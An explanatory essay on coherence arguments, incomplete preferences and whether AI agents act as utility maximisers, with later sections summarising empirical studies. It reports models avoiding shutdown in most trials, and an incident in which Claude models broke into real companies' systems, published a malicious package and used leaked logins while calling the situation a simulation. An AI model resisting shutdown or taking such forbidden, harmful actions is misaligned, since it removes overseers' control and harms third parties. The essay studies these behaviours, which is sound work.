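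Every utility function over populations therefore violates at least one condition. Total welfare violates Quality, because Z has a total of 3,003,000 and W only 100,000. An agent that maximised the total might create as many barely worthwhile lives as its resources allowed. Average welfare violates Dominance Addition, because the average falls from 100 in W to about 1.1 in X. An agent that maximised the average would prefer one person at 101 to eight billion people at 100. Eckersley points out that a weighted sum of the two measures may seem right for today's population, but if technology then permits a much larger one, the total can grow so large that the average no longer affects the choice. A function learned from human feedback also violates at least one condition if it gives every outcome a single number.

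The theorem implies that every complete ranking violates a conviction somewhere, but the ranking's best option may still be acceptable. The violation may concern populations that the agent could never bring about, or options far below the best one. An agent that can't affect who will exist never faces the choice between W and Z. Eckersley replies that small decisions by bureaucracies already involve the same tensions, and a strong optimiser has far more options than a bureaucracy.

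Someone can also reject one of the conditions. Michael Huemer has defended the Repugnant Conclusion, which says that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than any very happy population. A person who agrees can rank all four populations consistently. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build such a view into a machine while people disagree so much about it. That is a good reason for caution on behalf of humanity, but it doesn't rule out an individual endorsing a complete ranking.

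### Leaving the ranking incomplete

Eckersley's remedy is to make the objective itself uncertain, in one of two ways. The first is a partial ranking, which can leave two outcomes incomparable. He proves that a partial ranking must leave at least two comparisons in such a cycle undecided. If only the comparison between W and Z were undecided, the other three would settle it by implying that Z is better than W.

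The second is to give each comparison a probability, such as a 70% chance that X is better than W. Whichever complete ranking is correct, it violates at least one of the four conditions here, so the four probabilities of violation add up to at least 100% and the largest is at least 25%. In general, in a cycle of n comparisons, at least one has a probability of 1/n or more of violating the condition that requires it. An agent could act when the option most likely to be best leads the next most likely by a set margin of probability, and otherwise ask a person.

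Eckersley thinks the largest difficulty for partial rankings is choosing an action. An agent that can't rank its options could do nothing, ask for supervision, choose at random or do more research, but he considers none of these ideal. If a hospital system can't rank two patients for its one free bed, doing nothing leaves the bed empty, which may be worse than giving it to either patient.

An incomplete ranking can also allow extreme outcomes. Suppose an agent counts one population as better than another only if both its total and its average welfare are higher. A population of one ecstatic person may have the highest possible average, while a population of a trillion barely happy people may have the highest possible total. No alternative beats either population, so an agent that accepts any unbeaten option could choose either.

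Assigning probabilities to candidate utility functions doesn't help if the agent maximises their average, as in the land-use example, because that average is itself a utility function and must also violate one of the four conditions. The remedy therefore needs a different decision rule, and people would have to judge what outcomes that rule would produce under strong optimisation.

Eckersley also conjectures, without proof, that powerful agents that are certain of an open-ended objective will almost always try to disempower others, and that agents with uncertain objectives will try to disempower only those who probably threaten a wide range of objectives. The second conjecture is doubtful because an agent that can't decide between wilderness and cities needs land for both, so it may still have a reason to take land from other people.

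### Outcomes about which people have no settled view

Bales, Cohen and Handfield note in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* (2013) that incomplete preferences are ubiquitous in ordinary life, although orthodox decision theory gives no advice to people who have them. The philosopher Elliott Thornley gives an example in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album might prefer neither. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them choose it. If the dollar doesn't settle the matter, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap.

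Such gaps are probably more common far from everyday experience. Many people have no settled view on whether a million identical copies of one happy mind would count as a million lives or as one, because they have never had to decide. If their values leave the matter open, such outcomes have no true utility, and nobody can measure û's error on them.

However, a designer doesn't need a complete ranking. Among the outcomes the agent can reach, the function only has to score the acceptable ones above the rest. But the rest include every outcome that people neither endorse nor reject, many of which nobody has imagined. Since strong optimisation tends to lead to unfamiliar extremes, the designer can't treat these outcomes as rare exceptions.

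### The argument that capable agents must maximise

If present values don't supply a complete ranking, a designer might prefer an agent that doesn't need one. The coherence argument is supposed to rule this out. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* introduces the subject by asking why an AI would care that textbooks favour expected utility, the average of a utility function over the possible results of an action. The usual answer has three steps:

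1. If an agent's preferences violate certain axioms, someone can offer it a series of trades that leaves it worse off by its own standards.
2. A sufficiently capable agent will avoid such losses, so its preferences will satisfy the axioms.
3. An agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) illustrates the first step with circular preferences. Suppose an agent will pay a cent to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a cherry, and another to swap the cherry for an apple. After 1,000 rounds it has an apple, as it did at the start, and is $30 poorer.

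The third step is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. The weak consistency conditions mentioned at the outset are four axioms:

- **Completeness:** for any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as preferred as B, and B as C, then A is at least as preferred as C.
- **Independence:** mixing two gambles with the same chance of a third doesn't change which one the agent prefers.
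- **Continuity:** if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers B to some gamble between A and C, and prefers some other gamble between A and C to B.

Thornley objects to the first step. Their theorem isn't about exploitation, and he argues that none of the other theorems people cite proves that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid it. The Complete Class Theorem, for example, does concern strategies that lose by the agent's own standards, but it assumes Completeness and Transitivity.

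The best-known argument for Completeness uses preferential gaps. Someone has the egg and a dollar, and has no preference between the two together and the album, so they may trade both for the album. They also have no preference between the album and the egg alone, so they may then trade the album for the egg. Neither trade goes against their preferences, yet they have lost a dollar.

Thornley's solution is a policy of never choosing an option one likes less than something one has already turned down. Someone who gave up the egg and the dollar would then refuse the egg alone and keep the album. Thornley proves that the policy protects an agent from every trap of this kind and never requires it to act against its preferences. The proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows in advance which trades it will be offered, and that it can predict its own later choices.

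*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes a choice rule by Petersen that gives similar protection. It also notes that Johan Gustafsson, who developed the most extensive set of exploitation arguments, uses Completeness to derive the other axioms. His case for those axioms therefore fails if Completeness does.

Some critics reply that agents with gaps in their preferences will tend to make commitments that fill them. After the first swap, for instance, Thornley's agent behaves as if it preferred the album to the egg, and an observer might eventually find a utility function that fits all its choices. But if the agent had started with the album and a dollar and swapped them for the egg, it would have refused the album alone. The function that fits depends on the order of the offers, so this reply doesn't show that the agent had a fixed function from the start.

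An agent that violates an axiom of expected utility theory may still optimise strongly. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* proposes dropping the Continuity axiom and ranking outcomes by a list of numbers, compared in order like the letters of words in a dictionary. The agent could then put obeying a shutdown instruction before any gain in its task. No utility function that assigns a single number to each outcome can represent these preferences, but the agent could still pursue its first priority to an extreme.

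### What maximising some function implies

An agent that satisfies all four axioms may still be harmless. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, observes that any behaviour maximises some utility function. For a creature that only twitches, we can assign a utility of 1 to the history in which it twitches exactly as it does and 0 to every other history. The creature then maximises expected utility but has no plan to acquire resources or resist anyone.

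*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts this argument as technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and pursuing goals. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* likewise argues that some pressure towards goal-directed behavior remains, because an agent that cares about certain results but pursues them inconsistently would get more of what it wants by becoming consistent. This reasoning assumes that the agent already cares about results, so it doesn't apply to the twitching creature.

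The better reason to expect AI systems to have goals is how developers train them. *Math for AI safety* notes that the rewards used in reinforcement learning explicitly encode an objective. Developers who reward results over long tasks will tend to get agents that are good at producing results. This prediction depends on developers' choices, and different training could make it false.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* adds that maximising expected utility isn't always rational for an agent with limited computing resources, so a capable agent will at most approximate a maximiser. But an agent can go wrong without finding the exact optimum, as Schmidhuber's compression example showed.

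### Having values without optimising a verdict

Even an agent with goals might not have to search for whatever scores highest. In *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, Turner and Baker (2022) criticise designs in which one part of a system proposes plans and another grades them. If the first part optimises only for high grades, it will look for plans that the grader overrates.

They compare two children of a mother who wants her child to work hard and behave well. One child cares only about how she would rate each plan, while the other cares about working hard and behaving well. They act alike at first. But the mother has a crush on the gym teacher and unconsciously gives higher ratings to plans that involve time near him. As the first child learns to predict her ratings, he studies less and spends more time near the gym. If he became superintelligent, he might find that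 a strange sequence of scribbles on a blackboard would raise her rating from 8 to 10,000,000. The second child has no reason to look for such a sequence, because writing it isn't hard work.

Turner and Baker think the same problem would arise if the goal were to make diamonds, pet dogs or plant flowers, so they attribute it to the design rather than to the complexity of human values. The problem also gets worse as more plans are compared. Suppose all plans are equally good and the errors in their ratings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking of three plans is overrated by 0.85 on average, the best of a thousand by 3.2 and the best of a million by 4.9. A person who compares three research projects may choose badly but is unlikely to choose a disaster.

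A commenter on the post adds that an agent able to think about its own methods would expect a search through all possible plans to return one that exploits errors in its evaluation. The agent would reject such a search because the chosen plan would probably serve its interests badly.

The strongest reply is that any planner that chooses among many plans by their predicted value faces the same selection for overestimates. An agent that values hard work has to predict which plans involve it, and a wide search will favour plans for which that prediction is too high. Considering only three plans doesn't remove this selection if an earlier process picked those three from a vast number of possibilities. Turner answers that an agent with values tries to avoid errors in its predictions, whereas an agent that wants high grades seeks out errors in the grader.

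This answer works for errors that the agent would recognise as errors, but not if the agent has acquired slightly wrong values. One critic imagines a child who values challenging work, keeps enrolling in harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. Similarly, if training rewarded an agent for making pretty, transparent rocks when its designers wanted diamonds, the agent might fill the universe with quartz. It would have made no mistake by its own standards, so it would have no reason to check for one.

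Turner's approach removes one source of failure, an agent's deliberate search for flaws in a grader. Defenders of graders add that a good grader could examine the agent's reasoning as well as its finished plan, which would make the grader harder to fool. Neither approach removes the gap between the function or values that designers intend and those the agent ends up with. Turner and his critics disagree about how accurate learned values must be. Turner thinks they need to be fairly good but not perfect, because weakening one influence on a decision doesn't usually turn an agent against its other values.

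### Whether present AI systems behave like maximisers

Language models show consistent preferences when researchers ask them to choose between outcomes. *Utility Engineering* (2025) tested such choices for completeness, transitivity and agreement with expected utility. Such work has found stable rankings that the models' developers probably never intended, such as valuing people of some nationalities above others.

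Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether these rankings also motivate models. They fitted a utility function to the choices of each of seven models, and the functions correctly predicted 94% of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for imaginary competitions. If a model's work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. Other models judged pairs of texts without knowing which outcome was at stake.

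| Comparison | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort against none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better work, since a direct appeal improved it, but the outcomes they had ranked highly gave them no extra incentive. This is evidence that a model's stated ranking does not work as a general objective. It is weaker evidence about how models would act with real stakes, because a maximiser that didn't believe in the sponsor would also have had no reason to try harder.

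Resistance to shutdown is another sign to look for, because an agent usually can't finish its task once it is off. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, discusses a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. When the prompt told them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. An instruction to put shutdown above everything else reduced Grok 4's rate to 2%. In a separate investigation, Google DeepMind researchers eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining exactly how to comply.

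An agent with a fixed goal that didn't include obedience would resist shutdown however clearly people explained the request. These models seem to have taken much of their goal from the instructions instead. Thorstad adds that staying switched on may help with one goal but not with an agent's goals as a whole. An agent that also cared about human welfare would have a reason to accept shutdown if its actions were about to cause a catastrophe. This is a fair objection to the general argument that agents with goals will resist shutdown, but it helps only if the agent's goals give human welfare enough weight.

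In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave models the same task at least 30 times and divided their error into bias, the consistent part, and variance, the part that changes from one attempt to the next. A model that steadily pursued the wrong goal would make mostly consistent errors. In every task they tested, including science questions and programming, the share of error due to variance rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest, though this second trend was noisy.

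Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But the models they tested included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, and newer systems have since overtaken these. They also found that combining several attempts made the results more consistent, so a system that combines many unreliable attempts could behave more like a maximiser than any single attempt would.

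More recent models have pursued single tasks for many hours. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, covers four incidents in which the company's Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security exercises. In each exercise, the model was asked to retrieve a secret from a target machine and told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

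In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. It needed an email address to register, so it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, failed, and found a free email service instead. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that everything was a simulation. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with stronger signs that the internet was real, the model more often acknowledged possible harm but acted much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

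Anthropic describes this as recklessness, meaning a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task and a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way let the task continue. This resembles strong optimisation of a function that omits harm to others. The models didn't otherwise behave like maximisers of a fixed, open-ended function. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to escape oversight. One model stopped its attack when it realised its target was real, although it usually continued when Anthropic reran the same situation.

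The rate of such behaviour also varies between models. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. This time they were right, so we can't tell from the test what they would do to a real company.
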